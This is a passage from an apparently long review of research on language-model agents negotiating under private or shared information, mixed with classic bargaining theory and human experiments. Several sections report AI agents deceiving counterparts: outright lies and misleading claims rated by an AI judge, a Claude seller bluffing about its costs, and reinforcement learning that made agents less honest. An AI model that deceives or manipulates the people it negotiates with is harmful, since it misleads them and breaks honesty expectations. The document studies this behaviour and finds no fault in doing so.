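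The table shows the average shares of the surplus when only one side was informed, counting failed deals as zero.

| Model | Seller informed: buyer's share | Seller informed: seller's share | Buyer informed: buyer's share | Buyer informed: seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
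| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The uninformed side took more of the surplus in every case. This contradicts parts of the paper's discussion, which describe the uninformed side as conceding. Agents who alone knew the other side's limit also got between 6 and 21 percentage points less of the surplus than they did in games where neither side knew the other's limit.

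The agents' opening offers may explain this. Suppose the rice costs the seller $1.60 and is worth $2.60 to the buyer. An uninformed buyer knows only that the cost is between $1.20 and $2.10, and an uninformed seller knows only that the value is between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose also that an informed agent opens at the other's true limit, while an uninformed agent opens at the end of the range that favours it most, which is $1.20 for the buyer and $3.00 for the seller. They then settle at the midpoint of their opening offers.

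| Who knows the other's limit | Buyer opens at | Seller opens at | Final price | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.60 | $2.60 | $2.10 | 50% |
| Only the seller | $1.20 | $2.60 | $1.90 | 70% |
| Only the buyer | $1.60 | $3.00 | $2.30 | 30% |
| Neither | $1.20 | $3.00 | $2.10 | 50% |

The buyer's actual share with Sonnet 4.6 was 52%, 70%, 32% and 53% in these four conditions, so the rule's predictions are within 3 points each time. The real agents may not have followed the rule exactly, but it shows how knowing the other side's goals can hurt. An informed seller sees no point in asking for more than $2.60, and its more realistic demand pulls the compromise toward the buyer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues similarly suggest that informed agents concede toward an extreme price set by the other side.

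This looks more like a mistake than the strategic disadvantage Schelling described. The uninformed agent did not learn from the prompt that the other side knew its limit, so an informed seller could still have asked for $3.00, as it might have without the information. Neyman's result, that a player cannot lose by secretly becoming better informed, assumes that players use such options.

The informed agents tried to mislead their opponents. An AI judge that knew both limits rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means an outright lie, 1 a misleading claim and 2 withholding information without deceiving. In the games with one informed side, average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. The judge also rated how readily the uninformed agents believed what they heard. Those ratings averaged 2.25 to 2.69, between weighing claims critically (2) and tending to trust them (3).

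In one game where neither side was informed, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose lowest acceptable price for a loaf of bread was $1.32 said that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time". It later claimed it could not go below $2.30, and sold at that price to a buyer who would have paid up to $2.64. The bluff, or the high asking price, won the seller about three-quarters of the surplus. Informed agents were about as deceptive on average but less successful, perhaps because they asked for less.

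The experiment reveals little about efficiency. The agents made a deal in at least 97.5% of games in every condition, but the researchers had set the buyer's value above the seller's cost in every game. For the rice, both sides could always accept $2.10, and a known price that suits everyone removes the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified.

The theoretical prediction is also weaker here than in the desk example, because both agents submitted prices at once and neither could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An informed seller that expects a low bid in the last round does best by matching it, as long as the bid covers its cost. It is therefore not surprising that informed agents did not take nearly everything. But they did worse than uninformed agents, which suggests that they bargained badly.

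### An informed seller that gave more away

In principle, an agent that knows the other's price limit can easily exploit it. Exploiting knowledge of the other's goals takes more skill when a contract has many terms. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* also tests car negotiations in which only one agent receives the ranked summary of the other's priorities. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition. An agent scores 1 for its ideal contract and 0 for walking away.

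When only the seller knew the other side's goals, the buyer's average score was 0.069 higher than when neither side knew, and the seller's was 0.044 lower. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss is less certain. Informing only the buyer had little effect on either score.

These averages cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. The researchers state this for another experiment in the paper, and the standard errors imply it here. If the 22 failed negotiations in the seller-informed condition had been counted as zeros, the standard error of the buyer's score would have been at least 0.038, but the published figure is 0.015. The last three columns below count failed negotiations as zeros.

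| Who is informed | Buyer, deals only | Seller, deals only | Failed deals | Buyer, all | Seller, all | Total, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.566 | 0.388 | 0.954 |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.586 | 0.387 | 0.973 |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.561 | 0.314 | 0.874 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.627 | 0.360 | 0.987 |

The paper reports a small rise in the total when only the seller knows the other side's goals. If failed deals are counted, the total instead falls by about 8%, the buyer no longer gains, and the seller loses more. Informing both sides still raises the total by about 3.5%.

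The rise in failures may be due to chance. In another run of the uninformed condition, only 5% of negotiations failed, so the rate can vary substantially without any disclosure. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another language model, informing only the seller barely changed the failure rate (10% rather than 11%). With failures included, the total rose from about 0.94 to 0.99, and the buyer received all of the increase. Informed sellers did not benefit with either model.

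The sellers were prompted to use the buyer's priorities as leverage and give the buyer "just enough to accept". They often identified those priorities correctly, but tended to offer what the buyer wanted without getting much in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors or warranties, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the car's model or interior received almost the same price as those that did not.

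The analysis covered turns in which an agent moved its offer toward the other's wishes. If the agent was trading concessions, the same move should also have improved the terms it cared about most. Usually the move did not, and informed agents tended to get the least in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either agent proposed than on how much the two cared about price.

But a ranked summary is less useful for exploitation than an exact limit. The researchers compare the sellers with an ideal negotiator that offers the other side just enough to accept, and the summary did not reveal how much that was. The instructions also told agents that making a deal was important and that they should not "let perfect be the enemy of good". A seller given this advice might reasonably use its knowledge of the buyer to please the buyer.

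The researchers then tried to make the agents bargain more deliberately by having them write down, before each offer, something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package that combined the two. When both sides were informed, this trade plan left the scores in completed deals about the same, but failures rose from 13% to 20%. The plan did not bring the contracts closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing.

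One exchange suggests why. A buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller, following its own plan, offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both proposals were sensible, but neither agent built on the other's. There were too few extra failures to show that the plan did harm, but it clearly did not make knowing the other side's goals an advantage.

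### When the buyer always knows more

In many markets, one side has better information from the start. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a buyer that orders goods from a seller and resells them. The buyer knows whether demand will be strong (around 80 units) or weak (around 40). The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The buyer and seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

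A buyer that expects strong demand has a reason to act as if demand were weak, because the seller may then accept less. The buyer agents showed some sign of this tactic. It appeared in their reasoning, as coded by a language model, in an average of 13.8% of turns when demand was strong and 1.3% when it was weak. But impatient buyers used it least, although theory predicts that they will use it most.

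When both sides used the same model, the buyer received an average of 53.5% of the surplus. The average was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The buyers all had the same informational advantage, so that advantage alone cannot explain which side got the larger share. Because the buyer was always the informed side, the experiment does not show how much the information changed the buyer's share.

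Liang and Xu could compare the results with a theoretical equilibrium because they told the agents how quickly each side's gains shrank with delay. A gain loses 10% of its value each round at a patience of 0.9, and 60% at a patience of 0.4.

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

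All nine models divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. This protects the weaker party, whether its weakness comes from impatience or something else.

The protection was less reliable when different models bargained with each other. Two copies of Gemini 3 Pro divided the surplus almost evenly, with the buyer getting 54%. But Gemini 3 Pro took 79% as a buyer when the seller was Qwen3-Max. In its private reasoning, Gemini often worked out the consequences of each side's patience, and it opened by demanding 82–92% of the surplus. Qwen3-Max sellers mostly responded with modest markups over cost. An agent's generosity doesn't hurt its user when the other side is equally generous, so testing a model against itself can hide how easily others could exploit it.

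Differences in ability mattered too. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5 mini, the buyer kept 35% of the surplus. When they swapped roles, the buyer kept 52%. The weakest models also sometimes failed to protect their users' limits. In games between copies of the same model, 19.2% of negotiations with the lowest tier of models ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although the prompt forbade this, compared with none for the top tier.

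### What training changes

If knowing more hurts agents because they bargain badly, training might correct it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many times and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They trained some agents only as informed buyers and others only as informed sellers, each against an untrained and uninformed opponent. Each trained agent's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

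Trained agents got much better prices. Before training, an uninformed buyer facing an informed seller received an average of 63% of the surplus. After the seller had trained with CISPO, one of two algorithms the researchers used, the buyer no longer benefited from being uninformed. The average price in completed deals was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

The sellers bargained harder and lost deals as a result. With CISPO, the deal rate fell by 28 percentage points and the average price rose by 47% of the surplus, but the seller's payoff rose by only 0.18. The other algorithm, GRPO, produced a smaller price increase of 35% but a larger payoff gain of 0.31, because the sellers lost fewer deals.

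Training also made the agents less honest, although the reward did not measure honesty. On the judge's scale, honesty fell by about 0.35 for informed buyers, and by 0.44 with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO for informed sellers. Some untrained sellers also scored slightly lower when they faced trained buyers, so not every change in score reflects what an agent learned.

A trained agent may get a better price because it has learned to use what it knows or because it has become more demanding. The researchers also tested the trained agents in games where neither side knew the other's limit, which makes it possible to separate these explanations. The table shows how far training moved the price in the trained agent's favour, as a percentage of the surplus.

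| Trained agent | When it alone knew the other's limit | When neither side knew |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 45.4 | 20.5 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 45.9 | 12.2 |
| Seller, GRPO | 34.5 | 47.7 |
| Seller, CISPO | 47.2 | 48.9 |

Buyers improved much more when they knew the seller's limit, so they seem to have learned something about using it. Sellers improved at least as much when they didn't know the buyer's limit, which suggests they learned to bargain harder in general. The comparison is imperfect because a seller whose prices are already close to the buyer's limit has little room to improve, and because buyers trained only in games where they were informed may have learned to respond specifically to those prompts.

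The untrained opponents were also easy to exploit. A competent buyer would never have agreed to a price above its limit, whatever the seller knew. The result therefore probably exaggerates what a trained agent could do to a strong opponent.

A single model trained to play both roles against itself did not settle on an even split. Prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions, and the pair closed fewer deals. With CISPO, the average total payoff fell from 90% to 83% of the surplus when only the buyer was informed. In one game over a bag of salt, both agents sent bland messages about finding a fair price, but the seller opened at $7.00 for a bag worth $6.17 to the buyer, and they traded at $6.50.

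The effects of training depend on the method and the reward. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models in stages for negotiations in which neither side knew the other's limit. Imitating selected examples of negotiation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a stronger model then restored many of the deals but lost some of the extra surplus. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a loss.

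### Is the risk small or only small for now?

The results from untrained agents could mean that exploitation is a minor risk. Five models did worse when only they knew the other side's limit, and sellers in the car negotiations gained nothing from knowing the buyer's priorities. If language models consistently failed to benefit from such knowledge, a user could disclose a limit without losing much, even if the other side disclosed nothing.

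These agents were more likely poor at exploiting information, and later ones will probably be better. Their mistake is simple to correct, because an informed agent only has to open with the demand it would have made without the information. Some newer models already exploit what they know when they control the offers, as in the two-message games. Companies also have a reason to train or instruct negotiating agents to get better prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues needed only a small model and a reward for profit to produce a seller that took everything.

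Some users will also have better agents than others. Liang and Xu point out that in Anthropic's marketplace experiment, more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Users with weaker agents may therefore be at risk before most agents have learned to exploit information. A better agent may also use a disclosed limit later, after the negotiation has ended.

Keeping a limit private offers only partial protection, because a skilled negotiator can learn about it from the other side's responses. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models that did not know each other's limits. The most successful model opened with extreme demands and then conceded gradually, which won it the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. Buyers that made quick concessions revealed how much they were willing to pay and did badly.

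It is still unclear how much a well-trained agent could gain from disclosure when its opponent also bargains well. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trained agents faced weak opponents, and the agents in the car negotiations had no training for the task. A more useful test would train agents against opponents that also learn to defend their limits, then measure how much more each agent earns when only it knows the other's limit.

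## Why can parties with full information still fail to agree?

In Yao and colleagues' resource game, pairs that could see each other's goals still missed the joint optimum in half of their rounds. Some of these misses were mistakes, such as abandoned agreements. But negotiators who make no mistakes can also fail, because even when they know what everyone wants, they still have to choose among several good deals and rely on each other to keep the one they choose.

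### A game with too many solutions

Suppose two players can divide 100 between them. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. John Nash introduced this demand game in 1953. It involves no private information, because both players know the rules and all the payoffs.

A player who expects the other to demand 60 should demand 40, and a player who expects 40 should demand 60, so these demands are an equilibrium. So is every other pair that adds up to 100, from 50 and 50 to 99 and 1. Even two demands of 100 are an equilibrium, because neither player could gain by asking for less.

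Each player therefore has to guess what the other will do. Suppose each thinks the other is equally likely to demand 50 or 60. Demanding 50 would succeed half the time, for an average of 25, while demanding 40 would always succeed. If both demand 40, they leave 20 of the 100 unclaimed, and if both demand 60, they get nothing.

*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) tested whether expectations alone could determine the split. Players divided 100 lottery tickets, as in Roth and Murnighan's games, and knew that one could win $40 and the other $10. Each player made a demand. If the demands were incompatible, each chose whether to repeat their own or accept the other's offer.

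Suppose the players demand 80 and 50. The player who demanded 80 can get 50 for certain by giving in, so repeating the demand is the better choice only if the chance that the other player also repeats is below 37.5%. The player who demanded 50 would get only 20 by giving in, and should repeat unless the chance that the first player repeats is above 60%. One traditional theory assumes that the player with the lower limit gives in, which leads to the Nash solution. Roth and Schoumaker suspected that people's expectations also depend on experience.

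Each person played 25 games. Two of the three groups played the first 15 against a computer without knowing it. The computer's play trained one group to expect an equal split of the tickets and the other to expect 20 for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player, which equalises their expected winnings. The third group, the control, played only against people. In the last ten games, everyone played against members of their own group and could see how each opponent had recently behaved.

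| Group | $40 player's average tickets, when they agreed | Games without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to expect 20–80 | 27.3 | 9 of 50 |
| Control | 43.2 | 15 of 50 |
| Trained to expect 50–50 | 49.7 | 9 of 50 |

The groups' results showed no significant trend over those ten games. People with the same information and the same payoffs kept reaching different agreements because each group's expectations were self-fulfilling. The trained groups also reached agreement more often than the control group, though that difference could be due to chance.

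### When informed bargainers settle at once

A different set of rules leads to a single prediction. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and each round of delay shrinks the amount left to divide. The share of a payoff's value that remains after one round is *δ*, the same measure of patience that Liang and Xu used.

Suppose both players have the same patience, *δ*, and let *x* be the share the proposer gets. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* a round later, which is worth only *δx* now. The current proposer therefore has to offer *δx* and can keep the rest, so *x* = 1 − *δx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*). If *δ* is 0.9, the proposer asks for about 53 out of 100 and the responder accepts about 47. As *δ* approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*,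 sums up the result as "There is no bargaining!" because the responder always accepts the first offer.

Complete information is only one of the assumptions behind this result. Several others matter as much:

- The players take turns, so the responder considers a definite offer instead of guessing at a demand.
- Delay is costly. If it costs nothing and there is a final round, the player who makes the last offer can take everything. The games of Erdogan and colleagues, with a fixed number of messages, are closer to this version.
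- Nobody can commit to refusing a good offer. If players could bind themselves to reject anything below some share, many other divisions would become possible, as in the demand game.
- Each player cares only about their own payoff, and is sure that the other reasons in the same way.

The model also has only two players. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that no comparable model for larger groups has become standard.

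People seem to follow part of this procedure without being told to. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2021), a laboratory study of bargaining over several issues, successful pairs tended to alternate offers, with each offer halfway between the two latest demands. But when the surplus was large, greater risk-taking and conflicting ideas of fairness made agreement less likely.

### Competing standards of fairness

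Two people who both want a fair deal can still disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in a version of the game about a couple choosing an evening out. Two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and both get nothing if they choose differently.

| Joint plan | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Worse-off player | Product |
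|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides for both | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Players who know all the payoffs can still disagree if they follow different impartial principles. One who wants the highest total will choose Bach, one who wants the best result for the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky, and one who follows Nash will want to toss a coin. The same conflict arises over the 27/2 and 18/9 divisions in Yao and colleagues' game.

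Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple learning agents on this game and three others, with full knowledge of each other's rewards. They compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In games with one obviously cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In games with several reasonable outcomes, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones. Cheating cannot explain the failures in the concert game, because neither player gains from a mismatch.

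Stastny and colleagues then built agents that each had a list of acceptable principles and switched principles when the other agent seemed to be following a different one. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only if their lists shared no principle. But an agent willing to accept either of two principles always ends up following the one that an inflexible opponent prefers. A developer therefore has some reason to make an agent less flexible, even though two inflexible agents may fail to agree.

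This early experiment shows that full information does not rule out such failures. It is a poor guide to how often they would happen now, because its small agents could not talk, while language-model agents can discuss which principle to use.

In experiments with people, disclosure has sometimes introduced a competing standard for how to divide the stakes. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1979 experiment in which players divided lottery tickets. In one game, the prizes were $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. The eight pairs who knew only their own prizes split the tickets almost equally. The 11 pairs who knew both prizes gave the player with the smaller prize an average of 34.6 more tickets than the other, a split of about 67 to 33.

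The average for informed pairs fell between an equal split of the tickets and the 75–25 split that would equalise expected winnings. Their results also varied much more than those of uninformed pairs. Disclosure gave the players a second plausible standard, and pairs differed in how far they moved towards it.

A second standard does not always prevent agreement. When Roth and Malouf repeated the comparison with chips worth money instead of lottery tickets, only 7 of 184 games ended without agreement, and information had no significant effect on the failure rate. They also describe an earlier experiment by Nydegger and Owen, in which pairs sat at a table and divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so both received 40 cents. Roth and Malouf's players were anonymous and communicated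 by computer, which may be why their agreements varied more.

Failures were more common in Roth and Murnighan's games with prizes of $20 and $5. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the rates:

| Who knew both prizes | Failed, if players knew who was informed | Failed, if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
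| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Telling both players the prizes made little difference to how often they failed to agree, as long as they knew who was informed. When players didn't know who was informed, they failed to agree more than three times as often when both knew the prizes as when neither did. An experimenter who discloses goals to every agent should therefore also tell them that everyone has the same information.

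### One case file, two readings

People can also draw different conclusions from identical evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to judge what is fair in one's own favour. In the best-known design, described by Autor, one participant played a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000 and the other played the driver. Both knew they had read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case.

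Each participant first predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and both paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without a deal. If they failed to agree, the judge's award applied. They did not know that it was $30,560.

The experimenters varied only when participants learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the file, and others learned them after reading it and making their predictions, so the second group could not read it as advocates. Pairs who learned their roles first settled less often, although both groups had the same facts and stakes. Once the experimenters accounted for the differences in the two sides' predictions, the timing no longer seemed to matter. This suggests that learning their roles early made pairs less likely to settle by changing how they read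 the evidence.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then tried to reduce the bias. All participants learned their roles before reading. Half of the pairs also received a note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had to list the weaknesses in theirs before negotiating.

| | Ordinary instructions (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
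|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The exercise added no facts to the file, yet it prevented most of the failures. In earlier work, the researchers found that warning people about the bias did not help. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

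The participants were business students negotiating for marks, and some may have guessed the purpose of the exercise. However, Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study that linked the bias to failed negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides chose different school districts as fair comparisons for pay. That evidence is weaker, because negotiators may choose convenient comparisons strategically, and something else may explain both the choices and the strikes.

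More information can make parties' views of fairness more biased. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that extra background information increased this bias in simulated negotiations, and that strikes lasted longer when the bias was greater. Dezsoe and Loewenstein (2019) found that unequal gains from an earlier interaction could also lead a pair to form self-serving beliefs about a later dispute and fail to settle it.

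Harsanyi's fully rational parties would not disagree in this way, so his view seems a poor description of real negotiators.

### Commitments that collide

Bargainers can also fail to agree because each side tries to make itself unable to concede, as in Schelling's examples of the enforceable bet and the two incompatible oaths. A simple example shows why both may try this even though the other can too.

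Suppose two players would normally split 100 equally. Each can first announce publicly that they will accept no less than 80. The announcement has a 30% chance of binding them, perhaps because they would lose their job if they backed down. Otherwise, they can quietly drop it. Both can see who is bound before they settle. If only one is bound, that player gets 80 and the other gets 20, but if both are bound, there is no deal.

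| | Other makes no announcement | Other announces |
|---|---|---|
| Player makes no announcement | 50 | 41 |
| Player announces | 59 | 45.5 |

The table shows the player's average gain. Each player does better by announcing, whatever the other does, so both announce. They then average 45.5 instead of 50, because 9% of their negotiations fail. They would learn nothing from further disclosure, since they already know the payoffs, the odds and who is bound.

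When commitments are more likely to bind, a collision is more likely and the tactic is less attractive. If the chance of being bound is above 60% in this example, a player who expects the other to announce a commitment does better by staying silent. Both sides are therefore most tempted to try commitments that usually fail to bind.

Vincent Crawford reached a similar conclusion in 1982 with a more general model, in which players make demands and can later back down at a cost. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) summarises Crawford's finding that every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement if there is only a small chance that backing down will be very costly. The players in Crawford's model did not have full information, because each player's cost of backing down was private. But they could not have disclosed that cost beforehand, since they learned it only after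 making their demands.

The loss is small when commitments are very weak. In the example, the chance of failure is the square of the chance of being bound, so it falls from 9% to 1% if only one announcement in ten is binding. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both players' power to commit shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash solution that allows for unequal bargaining power.

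A user can make a similar commitment by ordering an AI agent never to accept less than 80. If the agent follows its instructions strictly and cannot consult the user, the commitment is almost certain to hold. If two users each give that order without knowing about the other's, they will get no deal, even if their agents can see all the payoffs.

### Deals that nobody enforces

A deal may also fail because a party could gain by breaking it. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two business partners earn 7 each if both work hard, but either can get 8 by slacking while the other works. Like the declining state in Fearon's commitment problem, a partner may refuse a good agreement because the other will have reason to break it.

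Repeated dealings can make the promise credible. Suppose a partner who slacks once gains 1 that day, but the other then slacks forever, which leaves each with 6 instead of 7 on every later day. If the partnership continues after each day with probability *δ*, the expected future loss is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is at least as large as the gain if *δ* is one half or more. Partners who expect to meet only once need a contract or some other outside enforcement instead.

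Some of Stastny and colleagues' agents enforced cooperation by cooperating until they detected cheating, then switching to a strategy that punished it. In one game, an agent could deviate from the plan with the highest total reward because it was following a fairer principle. The other agent sometimes mistook this for cheating and punished it. Punishment can therefore turn a disagreement about fairness into a wider breakdown, even when both agents know each other's rewards.

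### Five parties and a saboteur

In larger groups, each party also has to judge how the others will vote. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated projects such as a drone delivery service. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail, but the other four could always pass a deal without its vote.

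The agents' scores for each option were private, although each agent had a general description of what the others cared about. The experiment therefore tests whether accurate beliefs about the other parties' intentions are enough to produce agreement, not whether full transparency is.

The same five parties played 20 games, each lasting up to 15 rounds. After each game, the agents updated a trust score for every other party. Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Without trust scores, these models had reached agreement in 47% and 41.5% of games, respectively, in the main setting. By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly raise either model's agreement rate.

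Sarker and colleagues then told agents how to use the scores when making proposals and voting. To check whether any improvement came from better scores or from better use of them, they gave Grok agents the scores that earlier agents had formed without this guidance. The table shows agreement rates when one agent was a hard bargainer, instructed to hold out for more than its minimum.

| How agents formed the scores | Scores only | Same scores with guidance |
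|---|---|---|
| A statistical reputation formula | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| A fixed list of criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| The agent's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The guidance was useful mainly when the scores were informative. When Sarker and colleagues fixed every score at the same value, Grok agents with guidance agreed in only 49% of games, close to the 45.5% they reached with no scores. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers, adding guidance to the same scores raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Guidance also did little for Gemini, which often ignored its trust scores when voting.

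Many failures were near misses. In about 90% of the failed games between Gemini agents with trust scores in the main setting, one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected an honest proposal that gave all four honest parties at least their minimum. For Grok, this happened in up to 48% of failed games. The hard bargainer usually identified the saboteur, but recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the outcome.

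Part of this failure is a reasoning error, because an agent that distrusts one voter should see that it needs all the others. But the hard bargainers were also following instructions to hold out. One rejected a deal worth 77 to it because a deal worth 92 still seemed possible. DeepSeek V4 Flash agents reached agreement in 94.5% of games in the main setting without any trust scores, and almost never accepted less than their minimum. So the saboteur and the private scores did not make failure inevitable, and much of the failure came from how particular models bargained.

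### How to tell these causes from mistakes

Experimenters could separate these causes from mistakes by changing one rule at a time in a full-transparency game. In one condition, the software could remind each agent of the accepted split just before it orders. In another, it could place the agreed orders automatically. Reminders should help agents that forget the deal but do little to stop those that break it deliberately. If automatic orders prevent many more failures than reminders do, deliberate breach is the more likely cause. Experimenters would also need to count how often agents reach a deal, since agents may bargain harder if they know the deal will bind them.

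Letting agents revise their orders after a clash would reveal incompatible commitments. In the resource game, the software could warn both agents that their orders exceed the stock and let each change its order once, as in the second stage of Roth and Schoumaker's game. An agent that had miscounted should correct its order, while one that was holding out should repeat it. Raising the reward for winning the standoff should make holding out more common, but there is no obvious reason for it to cause more miscounting.

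Testing whether competing standards of fairness cause these failures requires two sets of equally hard problems. In one set, the same plan would have the highest total payoff, the highest product of payoffs and the best result for the worse-off agent. In the other, each standard would favour a different plan. If informed pairs fail equally often in both sets, disagreement about fairness is probably not the cause. Experimenters could also vary whether agents learn their roles before or after reading the facts, to see whether the agents show the same bias as Babcock and Loewenstein's participants.

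## Will agents reveal their goals truthfully?

When agents disclose their own goals, instead of an experimenter doing it for them, they can lie, exaggerate, be vague or say nothing, and the other side has to allow for this. Even an agent with no reason to hide anything may not realise that others need its information.

### How much can cheap talk convey?

Suppose a company's head office gives a department money for equipment. Only the department knows how much it needs, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Head office wants to give exactly that amount, but the department always wants 12 more. If head office believed every request, a department that needed 40 would ask for 52. Head office would learn to subtract 12, the department would then ask for 64, and so on. The department therefore won't report its exact need truthfully if it expects head office to believe it.

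Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in games of this kind the informed side can credibly convey only a range. Here the department can convey at most whether its need is below or above 26. Head office then grants the midpoint of the reported range, 13 or 63. A department that needs exactly 26 would like 38, which is 25 away from either grant, so it has no preference. One that needs less prefers 13, and one that needs more prefers 63, so neither gains by naming the wrong range. If the department reported exact figures, it could exaggerate slightly, but with two ranges any lie moves the grant by 50.

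The number of ranges depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. If the need lies between 0 and 1 and the department wants *b* more than it needs, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. The most ranges they can use is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. This gives seven ranges when *b* is 0.01 and two when it is 0.12. When *b* is 0.25 or more, talk conveys no information.

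The department is also hurt by its lack of credibility. Suppose each side's loss is the square of the distance between the grant and the amount it wanted. With two ranges, the department's average loss is 496. If it could commit to stating its true need, its average loss would fall to 144, and head office's would fall from 352 to zero.

Talk is less credible when a buyer and seller are haggling over a single price, because the seller always wants the buyer to pay more. But the buyer can sometimes believe a seller about which of two goods is better. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in which a seller has two goods, the buyer will buy at most one, and the seller doesn't care which one sells. Praising one good lowers the buyer's opinion of the other, so the seller has no reason to name the wrong one. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds.

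*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the department's role. Each model saw its bias *b*, the payoffs and a number between 0 and 1, then sent one message. The table shows how much the messages revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for full revelation. It omits Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

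| Bias | Most ranges possible in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than the theory predicts, as people often do in laboratory versions of the game. But they weren't strictly honest, because they usually stated the true number plus their bias. This gains them nothing if the receiver knows the bias and subtracts it, but a receiver who didn't know the bias would be misled by that amount.

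Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, had almost no effect. But when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20–99% of their messages. They could be strategically vague, but rarely were without this hint. Their openness in this game is a poor guide to how they would bargain, because the agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' price negotiations often misled each other.

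### When silence gives the answer away

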